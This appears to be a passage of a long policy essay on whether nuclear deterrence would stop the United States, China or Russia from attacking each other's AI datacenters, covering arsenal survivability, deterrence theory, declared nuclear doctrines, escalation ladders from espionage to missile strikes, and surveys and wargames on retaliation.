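The calculation also assumes that launchers fail independently, but many of China's have already shared a fault. In early 2024 American intelligence concluded that corruption had left some of the new silos with lids that would not let missiles launch properly. That spring, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos in one field, probably for repairs. Such a fault would leave an enemy with fewer missiles to destroy.

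A failure of command and control could prevent the whole force from firing. China's command is highly centralised, and its missile crews need orders from the Central Military Commission before they can fire. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a cyberattack or a strike on the leadership permanently stops those orders, and that otherwise the 99 percent figure applies. The chance of no retaliation is then 49 percent with 100 launchers and 24 percent with 300. It never falls below 20 percent, however many launchers China builds. Spare command posts and separate radio links could lower that minimum. Giving officers permission to fire if they lost contact with Beijing could also lower it, but would increase the risk of unauthorised war.

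### The case that a few warheads are enough

Many strategists think the number of warheads matters little, because no government would knowingly trade even a few of its cities for a political gain. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that leaders would see it as a catastrophic blunder to make a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities. Mao Zedong reasoned similarly. According to Zhang, he told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany.

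On this view, China was already safe with a much smaller arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues come close to saying this when they argue that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from firing at least some of the missiles it keeps in tunnels across its mountains. They also think an attack would probably follow a period of rising tension, which would give China time to put warheads on its missiles. Pimpale worries more about a surprise attack on launchers in their garages.

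China survived for decades with few missiles that could reach the United States, but this is weak evidence that the missiles deterred an American attack. For much of that time, the United States wanted China's help against the Soviet Union and had no reason to attack.

Bundy's argument is about how many warheads must reach their targets, and a larger arsenal makes it more likely that some will. If three surviving missiles are enough to deter, a state with 300 launchers can expect to have that many after an attack that destroys 99 percent of them, while a state with 100 can expect to have only one. Once dozens are certain to survive, extra launchers add little. China has probably reached that point against today's American forces if it has time to disperse and arm its missiles, but it might not have reached it against American forces with much better AI.

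### The Soviet threats of 1969

The Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 is a test case for deterrence with a very small arsenal. On 2 March, Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island, in the Ussuri River on the border. China had tested its first bomb less than five years earlier and had a few dozen weapons at most. It could deliver them only by bomber or by short-range missiles that could hit the Soviet Far East but not Moscow.

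The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, and its officials began to hint that they might use them. In August 1969 a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities, an idea Kennedy's envoy had raised in Moscow in 1963. China had been refusing to negotiate over the border, but in September Premier Zhou Enlai met his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport, and talks opened in October. Mao and other leaders left the capital before the talks because they feared the Soviets would use them as cover for a surprise attack.

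China's arsenal did not prevent the Soviet threats, which helped bring China to negotiate. But the Soviet Union did not attack. Its leaders had reason to fear a long war with China's enormous army, knew that the United States disapproved, and could not be sure of destroying every Chinese bomb. Historians cannot tell how much, if at all, China's few dozen weapons helped deter an attack. China's leaders had so little confidence in them that they fled the capital.

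The crisis also shows that a large arsenal does not always deter small attacks. Soviet nuclear superiority did not deter the ambush, because Chinese leaders expected a small clash to stay small. A government planning limited sabotage of a datacenter might expect the same.

China responded to the threat to its nuclear programme with weapons development and diplomacy, and did not try to damage the Soviet forces that threatened it. Zhang writes that China rushed the warhead for a longer-range missile, the DF-3, into production before testing it, and that the military proposed tactical nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. Mao also began to seek better relations with the United States.

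### China's motive to attack American compute

A larger arsenal weakens one of China's reasons to attack American datacenters. In the earlier example, where being disarmed was a loss of 90, an attack was worthwhile if Chinese leaders put the chance of being disarmed above 26 percent. If China had 100 launchers, and its leaders were certain that AI would give the United States a 99 percent chance of destroying each one and that the United States would then strike, they would face a 37 percent chance of being disarmed and would have reason to attack the datacenters first. With 300 launchers, the chance would be 5 percent, well below the threshold.

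Those figures leave out the damage that even an unsuccessful American strike would do to China. But a larger arsenal also makes a strike less likely. If nuclear war counts as a loss of 100, then under the earlier formula for a first strike, the prize that would justify attacking China rises from about 176 when China has 100 launchers to nearly 2,000 when it has 300. A Chinese leader who understood this could be less alarmed by improvements in American AI.

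Chinese leaders would be reassured only as long as they believed the 99 percent figure. If they came to think that AI would make it 99.9 percent, the chance of losing all 300 launchers would rise to 74 percent. More warheads also would not protect China from a runaway American AI or economic decline, so it could still have those reasons to attack however large its arsenal became.

A secure arsenal might make China bolder. If the United States could no longer hope to limit the damage from a nuclear war, its threat to start one over a datacenter would be harder to believe. The build-up could therefore give China more freedom to attack, even as it reduces China's need to. The reduced need seems likely to matter more for a missile strike, which would still put Chinese cities at risk. For quiet sabotage, where the risk of nuclear war is low anyway, the added freedom could be the larger effect.

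### American freedom to attack Chinese compute

China's build-up would make an American attempt to stop a Chinese AI project more dangerous. Under the earlier rule for attacks on datacenters, an American attack with a 5 percent chance of nuclear war broke even at an expected loss of 10 if the United States could limit the harm from such a war to 20, and at about 23 if the harm was 100. China's new missiles move the United States towards the second case, so an American president would need a much stronger reason to attack.

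The build-up also affects how likely China is to answer with nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that Chinese leaders might be less likely to overreact if they worried less about their arsenal. If that cut the chance of nuclear war from 5 percent to 2 percent, an American attack would break even at a loss of about 13, and the extra missiles would lose much of their deterrent effect. The US Department of Defense, however, thinks China increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to deter the United States from intervening in a conventional war, which would mean threatening to use them in response to more than a nuclear attack.

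Early warning could also lead China to mistake an attack on a datacenter for an attack on its nuclear force. Huawei's large datacenter and one of China's new silo fields, which has 90 silos, are both in Inner Mongolia. If China's sensors detected missiles heading for that region, its leaders might have only minutes to decide which was the target. A few Chinese silos with launch-on-warning orders could deter an American missile strike more effectively than hundreds of warheads in storage, but they would also make a mistaken nuclear launch more likely.

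### More warheads instead of sabotage

China could respond to the threat from American AI by enlarging its arsenal instead of attacking datacenters. It could build new launchers on its own territory, and they would remain useful after the United States had rebuilt any datacenters China destroyed. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives China's ability to expand its arsenal as a reason to doubt that a lead in AI would let the United States disarm China. Because China has its own AI industry, it could keep improving its second-strike capability. Each improvement would leave the United States too uncertain to attack, which would give China time to make the next one.

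China would have little time to expand its arsenal, however. Pimpale allows two to five years for preparing a disarming strike. In that time, China would add only 40 to 100 warheads at last year's pace of about 20 a year, but could add as many as 475 at the pace needed to meet the Pentagon's forecast. China has shown that it can dig silos quickly, but it would have to speed up warhead production before it was sure that it needed the extra warheads.

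China could strengthen its deterrent sooner by changing how it deploys the warheads it already has than by building more. Moving 100 of them from storage to missiles that could launch on warning, or keeping two submarines at sea, would protect it better against a surprise attack than adding 400 warheads to storage. Whether China takes these steps depends mostly on whether Xi trusts his officers, which has little to do with American AI.

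China could also expand its arsenal while sabotaging American AI. A cyberattack that delayed American AI by six months would give China time to build roughly 40 more warheads at the faster pace, add decoys and improve its communications. But if the Americans traced the attack, they might speed up their own weapons programmes. Zhang expects the size of China's build-up to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States chooses to build, so sabotage meant to protect China's second strike could increase the number of warheads it needs.

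## Would a state use nuclear weapons over a datacenter?

If China destroyed a datacenter in Tennessee and the United States destroyed a Chinese city in return, China could still hit American cities. The president would have risked millions of lives to avenge a building that its owner could replace in about two years, so Chinese leaders may doubt that any president would do it.

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a conference in August 2026 that using America's strategic nuclear options could cause a catastrophe "way out of proportion to whatever we're fighting about". According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), he thought it more plausible that political leaders would refuse to use them. Colby was talking about regional wars, most of which have higher stakes than a single datacenter.

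### The stability-instability paradox

The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in his 1965 essay *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror* that secure nuclear arsenals make small attacks safer to carry out. If both sides know that an all-out nuclear war would destroy them, neither will start one over a small attack. Strategists now call this the stability-instability paradox.

Secure arsenals reduce China's need to attack datacenters, but they also make an attack safer, which is a problem for the view that such attacks are irrelevant.

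Snyder also saw a case for the opposite conclusion. When neither side fears a disarming first strike, a state might fire one or two nuclear weapons in a limited war without expecting an immediate all-out response. Small wars could then gradually turn nuclear, and fear of this might deter conventional attacks as well. Which effect is stronger depends on whether leaders think they could control a limited war.

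### Threats that leave something to chance

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, addressed the credibility problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that even if a government cannot credibly threaten to deliberately start a nuclear war that would destroy its own country, it can credibly make a threat that leaves something to chance, by starting a confrontation that might escalate out of its control. He compared the brink of war to a curved slope on which people may slip while trying to frighten each other, rather than a cliff from which somebody decides to jump.

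After an attack on a datacenter, the United States might bomb a Chinese missile base, send more submarines to sea and put its bombers on alert. A president could plausibly order all of these, and each would make nuclear war a little more likely. If every day of fighting carried a 1 percent chance of nuclear war, the cumulative risk would reach about 5 percent after five days and 26 percent after a month. China would have to take that risk seriously even if it was sure the president didn't want nuclear war.

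In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) distinguishes three ways a conflict can escalate. In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly crosses a line because it thinks this will help. Accidental escalation results from something nobody planned, such as a malfunction. Inadvertent escalation happens when a government does what it meant to do, but its opponent sees the act as more threatening than it was. For example, China might destroy a datacenter to delay a training run, but American commanders might think it was trying to blind them before a larger attack.

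Zatsepina thinks AI in warning and decision systems could make inadvertent escalation more likely, because software can work as designed and still misread an opponent's intentions. The AI could also leave leaders less time to correct the mistake.

Schelling's kind of threat works only on leaders who believe that events could escape their control. In *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found that Chinese strategists generally doubt that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited, but are fairly confident that a conventional war would not turn nuclear. Leaders who shared that confidence might underestimate the risk that bombing a datacenter would lead to nuclear war, and so be less deterred by it.

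### Resolve

The idea behind Fearon's auction appears earlier in Robert Jervis's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), which argues that the outcome of a nuclear crisis depends mainly on resolve, or how much risk each side will accept to get its way. Robert Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990) analyses contests of resolve mathematically.

A simplified version of the reasoning goes as follows. Let s be what a state would lose by giving in, N what it would lose in a nuclear war, and r the risk of war if it holds out. If the state expects its rival to back down unless war breaks out first, holding out is worthwhile when

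r × N < s.

The most risk it will accept is therefore s / N. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nuclear war is a loss of 100 and that leaving an attack on one datacenter unpunished would be a loss of 5 for the United States. The United States would then accept a risk of up to 5 percent. If China expected to lose 30 by letting the American project continue, it would accept up to 30 percent, and could keep raising the risk after the Americans had stopped. But American leaders might think that tolerating one attack would invite many more, which could raise their loss to 30 or higher.

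Jervis thought the side defending the status quo usually has the advantage, because people tend to care more about keeping what they have than about gaining something new. In a dispute over a datacenter, both sides could see themselves as the defender, so each might expect the other to give way. The Americans would be defending their own territory, and the Chinese a balance of power that superintelligence might overturn.

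In Powell's models, the more resolute side doesn't always win, because neither side knows how far the other will go. AI would make this harder to judge. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, contrasts superintelligence with the first Soviet atomic bomb. American and British aircraft detected that bomb's test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, though some senior American officials still refused to believe the evidence. No comparable test would reveal a rival's superintelligence, so an American president might not know how frightened China's leaders were, or whether they had good reason to be.

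Powell's later paper, *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), describes a trade-off states face when deciding how much force to use in a limited war. More force improves the chance of winning but also raises the risk of nuclear escalation. Attacking one datacenter carries little nuclear risk but barely slows the victim's AI, while attacking 50 might slow it a great deal at a much higher risk.

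Some scholars think the number of warheads matters more than Jervis thought. In a 2013 study of past crises, Matthew Kroenig found that the side with the larger nuclear arsenal was more likely to win. But Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found in the same year that nuclear weapons did little to help states extract concessions. There have been few nuclear crises, and none was about a technology that might cancel one side's deterrent. If Kroenig is right, though, China would have to worry about America's larger arsenal even if it cared more about the outcome than America did.

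### What the United States has declared

The American, Russian and Chinese governments have published policies on when they might use nuclear weapons. None of these policies mentions datacenters or AI in describing the attacks that could bring a nuclear response, but the American and Russian policies are worded broadly enough to cover some attacks on datacenters.

The first Trump administration's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (Department of Defense) said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on the "civilian population or infrastructure" of the United States, its allies or its partners, and attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, command and control, or warning systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the previous review, in 2010, also reserved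 nuclear weapons for extreme circumstances but used the phrase much more narrowly.

A datacenter is infrastructure, so the 2018 wording would permit a nuclear response to the loss of one, but it doesn't commit the United States to respond that way. The administration left "significant" and "strategic" undefined and said it wanted to keep some ambiguity. It also said its list of examples was incomplete, so the absence of datacenters from the list means little.

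The Biden administration used more cautious language. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* set a "very high bar" for using nuclear weapons but said they were still needed to deter a "narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks" besides nuclear ones. Its statement of policy did not mention infrastructure. The administration considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, but rejected this because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage. It also acknowledged that in some circumstances a nuclear threat against China or Russia "may not be credible" and other responses might be available. Those circumstances would seem to include the loss of one commercial building.

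The 2018 wording is now the better guide. In March 2026, Colby told the Senate that he planned no new formal review and thought the policy from Trump's first term was very good (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*). In August, Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, confirmed that the policy had not changed. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), the United States would still consider using nuclear weapons first after a non-nuclear strategic attack on itself or its allies.

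Colby and Correll are also reviewing which nuclear weapons the United States should have. They want more limited options, which probably means more short-range weapons with smaller explosions. A president might be more willing to use one small weapon against a remote military base than to destroy a city, so a threat to launch such a strike over a group of datacenters would be somewhat easier to believe. But China could reply with a small nuclear weapon of its own, and the exchange could escalate.

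The review could also weaken American threats by putting less emphasis on damage limitation, as NBC News reported it would. Supporters of a larger arsenal object that a threat to use one small weapon is credible only if the United States would also have the advantage in a bigger exchange. The details are still secret. Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans* reports that two Democratic senators asked the Pentagon on 24 November for a classified briefing.

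Limited nuclear strikes could also threaten Chinese compute. In 2022, when he was out of government, Colby recommended that limited nuclear strikes against China focus on targets its government valued, and ideally weaken its present or future ability to wage war. A large AI datacenter would fit that description.

Vague threats of nuclear retaliation may still deter attacks. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja note in AI Frontiers that American generals have suggested they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is some evidence that ambiguity works, but rivals have had little to gain from blacking out the United States in peacetime. A state that feared superintelligence would have a much stronger motive to attack, and it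 could choose a target that seemed safe to hit without provoking a nuclear response.

### What Russia has declared

Russia's list of conditions is more specific. The Russian Federation (2024) published it in a statement of nuclear policy that President Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024. Apart from attacks with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, Russia might use nuclear weapons if:

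- it had reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way to its territory or an ally's;
- an enemy's actions affected "critically important state or military infrastructure" whose loss would disrupt a Russian nuclear response;
- a conventional attack on Russia or Belarus created a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity;
- it had reliable data that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons had taken off and crossed its border.

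The conditions about missiles and aircraft apply whatever the target is. An enemy that attacked one ordinary Russian datacenter with conventional ballistic missiles would meet a condition for nuclear use, even though the datacenter would hardly count as critical to the state. The condition about infrastructure would cover a datacenter that helped Russia detect an attack or send orders to its missiles, but not one that ran chatbots.

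Russia also says it will treat aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state takes part or supports it. The United States might therefore still risk nuclear retaliation if it helped a non-nuclear ally bomb a Russian site instead of bombing the site itself.

Under the previous version of the policy, from 2020, a conventional attack had to threaten "the very existence of the state" to justify nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The change lowers the declared threshold, but Russia has reasons to exaggerate. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish research institute PISM, interprets the revision as an attempt to frighten NATO countries out of helping Ukraine, and doubts that it made nuclear use in that war more likely. Zatsepina describes coercive signals and deliberate ambiguity as normal parts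 of Russian deterrence. The published conditions are therefore partly a threat, and a poor guide to how Putin would respond to an attack on a datacenter.

### China's no-first-use pledge

China has promised since its first nuclear test never to use nuclear weapons first. Its State Council Information Office repeated the promise in the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), which says the pledge applies "at any time and under any circumstances". The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls the white paper the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in about 20 years.

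Taken literally, China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first means that the United States could destroy every datacenter in China with conventional missiles without provoking a nuclear response. Scholars disagree about whether to take the pledge literally.

Much of the dispute over China's no-first-use pledge concerns conventional attacks on its nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation*, written about an earlier white paper, notes that China had not officially exempted such attacks from the pledge. But some Chinese officials said privately that they would regard such an attack as nuclear, which would free China to respond with nuclear weapons. The article also argues that such an absolute pledge is not credible in some situations. A government might well abandon it if the alternative was to lose its missiles one by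 one.

*The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a 2004 textbook for officers of China's missile force, discusses lowering the nuclear threshold if a stronger enemy's conventional attacks threatened major strategic targets, such as nuclear power stations, large dams or the capital. Some foreign scholars read this as preparation for using nuclear weapons first. Others think it describes nuclear threats meant to stop the attacks, which would strain China's no-first-use pledge without breaking it.

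Bombing a datacenter is less dangerous than bombing a dam or a reactor, because it would not flood or poison a city. A datacenter might still count as a major strategic target if Chinese leaders thought their country's future depended on it. No public text settles this, and the textbook is more than 20 years old.

In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), Caitlin Talmadge argued that an American conventional campaign could destroy or threaten so much of China's nuclear force that Chinese leaders might use nuclear weapons while they still could. On this view, the risk depends on whether the attacks seem to endanger the nuclear force, whatever their actual purpose. One missile strike on a datacenter near Beijing probably would not give that impression, but repeated strikes near the silo fields of Inner Mongolia might.

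The American government doesn't fully trust China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. In 2022, the Department of Defense warned that China's larger arsenal could allow it to adopt new strategies, including limited first use of nuclear weapons. American planners would therefore see some risk of a nuclear response to bombing Chinese datacenters, though less than if China had made the same threats as Russia.

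China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first reduces its deterrence. Since 1994, China has proposed that all five officially recognised nuclear powers make the same promise to each other. If the United States accepted and China believed it, neither could use nuclear threats to protect its datacenters from conventional attack.

### Four attacks on datacenters

The table applies these policies to four conventional attacks, each on the victim's own soil.

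| Target | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| One remote commercial site at night | Possible in principle, if the attack counts as "significant" | Not covered, unless the attacker uses ballistic missiles | Ruled out |
| A site where many people die | More clearly covered, as an attack on civilians | Still not covered, unless the attacker uses ballistic missiles | Ruled out |
| A site that serves military command | Covered if it supports nuclear command or warning | Covered if its loss would disrupt a nuclear response | Ruled out, though some officials have privately disagreed about attacks on nuclear forces |
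| Dozens of sites at once | Very likely covered | Covered if Russia detects a mass launch across its border | Ruled out, but the pledge would be under great strain |

A deliberate nuclear response to the loss of one remote datacenter is almost inconceivable. The attack might kill a few guards and technicians, while nuclear retaliation would kill vastly more people and turn the victim's allies against it. The main nuclear danger would come before the missiles landed, while the victim was still unsure what they carried and where they were going, and during any fighting that followed.

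Deaths would probably affect the response more than the loss of chips would. Thousands of people may work at a large site during construction, and a daytime attack could kill hundreds of them. In 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people, including an American congressman. President Reagan condemned the Soviet Union and imposed modest sanctions but did not use force. Deliberately killing hundreds of people in Tennessee would create far more pressure for military action, as the attacks on Pearl Harbor and on 11 September 2001 did. The first American response would still almost certainly be conventional, and the nuclear risk would come from the war that followed.

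If a datacenter served military command, its destruction could look like the start of a first strike. An attacker may not know which datacenters have that role. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud-computing contracts worth up to $9 billion in total, so datacenters that look purely commercial may also do military work. The Modern War Institute says it is unclear how far American conventional systems that use AI will overlap with nuclear command. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of American nuclear forces, told the Senate only that the military would add AI in a "tailored" way.

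Losing one such site should not disable a nuclear command system built from many separate parts. American commanders would check whether their radars, satellites and radio links still worked, and a few hours without further attacks would reassure them. But they might raise the alert level in the meantime, and China might see that as preparation for a nuclear attack.

A government could reduce this danger by keeping nuclear command work out of commercial AI datacenters and telling its rivals so. Rivals would then have less reason to fear a nuclear response if they bombed those datacenters, so a government might be tempted to do the opposite and move military work into its most valuable AI sites to protect them. This would deter a cautious rival, but if a rival attacked anyway, the chance of nuclear war would be higher.

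Attacking dozens of sites at once would be the most dangerous kind of attack. Warning systems would detect many missiles heading for targets across the country, and leaders would have to decide within minutes whether their nuclear forces were among the targets. Even if they waited and found their forces intact, they would probably conclude that a general war had begun.

The economic damage alone would not justify a nuclear response. If other sites cost as much per megawatt as Colossus 2, destroying half of the computing capacity Epoch AI tracks would cost about $300 billion, or roughly 1 percent of annual US GDP. The wider losses could be several times larger without threatening the country's existence. A president would have a much stronger reason to risk nuclear war after concluding that more attacks would follow, or that the United States would fall permanently behind a hostile superintelligence.

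The argument that deterrence restrains nuclear powers from attacking each other's datacenters is therefore strong for a campaign large enough to stop a country's AI development, but weak for an attack on one site. Attacks of intermediate size are the hardest to judge, because five or ten strikes might delay a leading company by many months without looking much like a general war.

### Conventional retaliation

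A state could deter an attack on its datacenters without threatening nuclear war. It could threaten to bomb the attacker's datacenters, sink its ships, cut off its trade or seize its assets. A president would be more willing to order these than a nuclear strike, so the threats are easier to believe. In 2018 the Department of Defense told potential enemies that the United States could identify an attacker and would defeat non-nuclear strategic attacks.

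The earlier rule shows how much this could matter. Suppose China expected a loss of 90 from American success in AI, on the scale where nuclear war is a loss of 100. Destroying one datacenter might avert 2 percent of the 90, a gain of 1.8. If conventional retaliation and reduced trade caused China a loss of only 2, the attack would not be worthwhile even with no risk of nuclear war.

Destroying dozens of sites might avert 30 percent of the loss, a gain of 27. If the attack's other costs were only 2, deterring it would take an added nuclear risk of 25 percent. If conventional retaliation raised those costs to 20, a nuclear risk of 7 percent would be enough, and if it raised them to 27 or more, it would deter the attack on its own. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a state with a believable conventional threat can rely less on a doubtful nuclear one.

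Conventional retaliation has limits. If the United States responded to the loss of a datacenter by destroying one in return, the exchange would suit China, and Russia has no comparable site to lose. To hurt either country more, the United States would have to hit ports, factories or military bases, which would widen the war. A government that expected a rival's AI to destroy it might also accept the loss of a few ships. And a victim can retaliate only if it knows who attacked it, which is far easier to establish after a missile strike than after covert sabotage.

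### Allies and company property abroad

Extended deterrence, a promise to use nuclear weapons if necessary to protect another country, is harder to believe than a promise to defend oneself. In 1961 French President Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris, and France built its own nuclear weapons partly because de Gaulle doubted that it would.

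The United States tries to make its promises to defend allies more believable by signing treaties, stationing troops in their countries and keeping some nuclear weapons in Europe. An attack on one of those countries would probably kill American soldiers, which would make it hard for a president to stay out of the war. Even so, NATO's treaty obliges each member only to take the action it considers necessary.

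None of these arrangements protects a company as such. If China bombed an American-owned datacenter in Japan, the United States would have to respond because China had attacked Japan, and a Japanese car factory would have the same protection. In a country with no American defence treaty, the United States might have no obligation to respond. The 2018 policy mentions attacks on the infrastructure of "partners", a looser term than "allies", but few governments would expect the United States to risk its cities over a rented datacenter in a partner country. American companies learned in March 2026 that their datacenters in the Gulf were not safe even from Iran, which has no nuclear weapons.

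Other nuclear powers promise less. China's State Council Information Office stated in its 2025 white paper that China has never provided a nuclear umbrella for another country. A Chinese company's datacenter in South-East Asia would therefore have no declared nuclear protection. Russia extends its nuclear protection against conventional attack to Belarus, but it lists attacks on Russian facilities elsewhere as grounds for nuclear use only if the enemy uses weapons of mass destruction.

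A nuclear power that wanted to hurt a rival's AI companies would therefore run less risk of nuclear war by attacking their foreign sites than by attacking sites in the rival's own territory. But it would gain less from attacking the foreign sites, because American companies have most of their largest datacenters in the United States.

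## Sabotage, cyberattack and missile strike carry different nuclear risks

A missile strike is probably the riskiest way for an attacker to slow a rival's AI. A state could also spy on AI companies, interfere with training, or hack a site's power supply. The victim is less likely to retaliate against a quiet attack than against a missile strike, so a government that fears nuclear war may choose a quiet attack instead of leaving the rival's AI alone.

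### The ladder of attacks

Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They arrange the possible attacks as a five-step ladder from espionage to open war. The table lists the steps with rough judgements of how each would look to the victim.

| Attack | Would the victim notice? | Could it identify the attacker? | Likely deaths | Risk of nuclear use |
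|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Often not for months | Sometimes | None | Negligible, unless the spies enter nuclear networks |
| Covert sabotage | It might look like a fault | Slowly, with some doubt | Usually none | Very low |
| Overt cyberattack | Yes | Probably, but not at once | Few, unless power cuts spread | Low in peacetime, higher in a crisis |
| Physical attack on a datacenter | Yes | Within minutes, if it is a ballistic missile | A few to several hundred | Low for one site, but serious if the weapon might be nuclear |
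| Wider hostilities | Yes | Yes | Possibly thousands | Highest |

Governments constantly spy on each other's companies, and no nuclear power has gone to war over it. But a hacker who can read a system can often damage it too, so the victim may not know what the intruder intends. In December 2025 the Pentagon told Congress that the Chinese hacking campaign Volt Typhoon had "burrowed into U.S. critical infrastructure" and could disrupt the American military in a conflict, according to Deseret News (2026). *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) considers whether, in a crisis, the United States or China might strike first after mistaking spying for preparation to attack. It also notes that most studies have found little connection between cyberattacks and escalation.

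Covert sabotage might involve an insider who tampers with training data, or hackers who make a model worse. Hendrycks and colleagues also count the theft of a finished model as covert sabotage, a step above ordinary spying. They point out that training results are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, so a company might blame a disappointing model on bad luck. Even if the Americans discovered the sabotage, they might blame the wrong country, since both China and Russia would have a motive.

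The nuclear risk of an overt cyberattack is harder to judge. In *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, Schneider (2020), a political scientist at the Hoover Institution, draws a similar ladder for international conflict in general. She puts ordinary cyber operations near the bottom, beside sanctions and diplomacy, but leaves open where to put cyber operations that have violent or overt effects or that target nuclear command. In her scheme, physical damage and harm to civilians both make an act more serious. A cyberattack on a power station that also supplied hospitals could therefore be more provocative than a missile strike on a remote datacenter at night, even though it is lower on the ladder of Hendrycks and colleagues.

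Delaney's longer list includes hiring local criminals to damage a site and murdering leading AI researchers, both of which are violent but deniable. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks on datacenters would probably be unnecessary because cyberattacks could be enough.

The same attack may be more dangerous in a crisis than in peacetime. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue that cyber operations relieve pressure in peacetime by giving leaders a non-lethal way to act, but are more likely to provoke the other side in an acute crisis. If China disabled an American datacenter while the Chinese fleet was gathering near Taiwan, American commanders might take it as the start of a war.

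### Surveys on retaliation

Americans seem less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack that does the same harm. Schneider and Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, tested this in a survey experiment published in a journal in 2019. According to their earlier account in Good Authority, they recruited almost 1,100 Americans through an online labour market. Each person read about an attack on critical American infrastructure. The researchers varied how much damage the attack did and whether the attacker used hackers, aircraft or nuclear weapons.

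In scenarios where an attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent of respondents supported retaliatory airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 percent if it was a conventional attack and 62 percent if it was a nuclear attack. Kreps and Schneider concluded that Americans would see nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack as excessive, which would make it hard for a president to threaten it convincingly.

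They suggest several explanations. The culprit in a cyberattack is harder to identify, and people might die days later, when the water or power failed. Respondents may also have struggled to imagine hackers killing thousands, because it had never happened. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of the same question, says the reason is still unclear.

The sample was small for a survey with at least six versions of the story. If the groups were equal, fewer than 200 people read each version, so each percentage could be off by seven points or more. People who take surveys for pay are not typical of the country, and these respondents faced no consequences for their answers. All of them were American, so the results are weak evidence of how China would respond to an American cyberattack.

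Other surveys had similar results. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a survey in which 800 people chose a response to a cyber crisis. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent preferred minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and only 18 percent wanted escalatory offensive action. But *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found more support for revenge. Americans in its experiment supported answering a cyberattack in kind, and wanted a stronger response as damage and deaths increased.

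A cyberattack that shut down a datacenter and killed nobody would be much milder than the one Kreps and Schneider described. If only a minority supported airstrikes even after an attack that killed thousands, the public would be unlikely to demand them over lost chips. A president might still order airstrikes if told that the lost work was vital to national security.

### Wargames on nuclear command

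Cyberattacks on nuclear command and control carry a different risk, because they could prevent a state from retaliating at all. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) studied them with a wargame that 580 people played in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

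The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons for a while. They told others that the neighbour had the same weapon against them. The remaining teams were given both conditions or neither.

| Team's situation | Went on nuclear alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Had the cyber weapon, own command safe | 41 percent | 21 percent |
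| Had the cyber weapon, own command vulnerable | 38 percent | 11 percent |
| No cyber weapon, own command vulnerable | 28 percent | None |
| No cyber weapon, own command safe | 28 percent | None |

Many players on the vulnerable teams said the vulnerability had made them more cautious, although many scholars had expected these teams to fire early, before they lost the ability to fire. The teams with the cyber weapon took greater risks. In the second crisis, more than four-fifths of them used it, and many combined it with plans to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces by other means. Over 30 percent of the teams without the weapon included one in their plans anyway.

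Some of the vulnerable teams created another danger by giving junior commanders or automatic systems the power to launch, so that an attack on the command network could not prevent retaliation. One team told its commanders to use nuclear weapons in response to a successful cyberattack on the network alone.

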